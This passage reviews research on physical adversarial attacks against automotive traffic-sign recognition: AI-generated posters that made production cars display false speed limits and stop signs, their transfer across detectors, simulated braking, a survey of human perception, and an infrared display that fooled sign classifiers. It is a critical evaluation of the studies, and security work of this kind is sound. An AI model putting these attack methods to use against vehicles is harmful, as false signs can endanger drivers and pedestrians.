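The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and tested them on the built-in sign readers of two production cars from leading brands. The posters were meant to make the cars display a 5 km/h speed limit and, on one of the cars, a "Children Crossing" sign. The researchers drove past each poster ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run they moved the car away and checked that its memory had cleared, so that one success could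 not carry over to the next. The cars displayed the false sign 97% of the time.

That contrasts sharply with the 28 failures out of 30, but Ma and colleagues used different cars and signs, and their posters transferred much better. In a digital test with eight detectors, their pictures produced a false stop sign 82.7% of the time on average. An SIB pattern designed for the same purpose worked 98.6% of the time on YOLOv3, the detector it was made for, but between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time on the other seven. The results on the two cars therefore don't show how much of the success came from better transfer and how much from needing only one reading.

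The posters also worked in many frames, not just from a single lucky view. In outdoor videos at distances up to 30 metres, a detector read the false speed limit in more than 96% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night. It read the false stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that spatial memorisation could make the attack succeed every time, even at night. Their argument would be stronger if the detector's readings at different moments were independent, but they tested the commercial cars only in daylight.

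A car that reads a sign only once may show a symbol on the dashboard without braking. Ma and colleagues ran ten simulated drives with each of four kinds of false stop sign. The kind they designed made the car stop every time, and the other three never did. They attribute the difference mainly to distance, since the car recognised the three older kinds only from close up, too late to affect its decisions. Whether a false sign stops a car therefore still depends on how often and how early the car recognises it.

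The posters may have gained much of their robustness without a long search for it. Producing one took 27 minutes, compared with 47 for SIB and 63 for FTE, and Ma and colleagues attribute the shorter time to fewer rounds of EOT. They suggest that pictures from text-to-image models are naturally robust to changes of view. But without the term *L<sub>d</sub>*, the pictures fooled the detector less than 1% of the time. The search also included random placements and other transformations, so the shorter running times are only indirect evidence of how robust a picture would be if the search had left them out.

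Most people were not fooled the way the cars were. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign of the relevant type, compared with 90% for genuine signs. But only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so a poster of this kind might still attract attention.

### An infrared display on a moving approach

A later vehicle test, reported in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), went back to using research models. The researchers attached a small infrared display to a 30 km/h sign with magnets. People cannot see infrared light, but a camera without an infrared filter recorded the display as a bright circle. The researchers drove a car with such a camera towards the sign from 30 metres away in an indoor car park, at no more than 10 km/h. Most of the classifiers they tested misread the sign in a large share of the frames.

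They did not use the car's own sign reader, whose camera may well filter infrared light. They also scored the attack by the share of misclassified frames. A car with spatial memorisation would need only one correct reading during the approach to store the right speed limit, though a single misreading might also make it store a wrong one.
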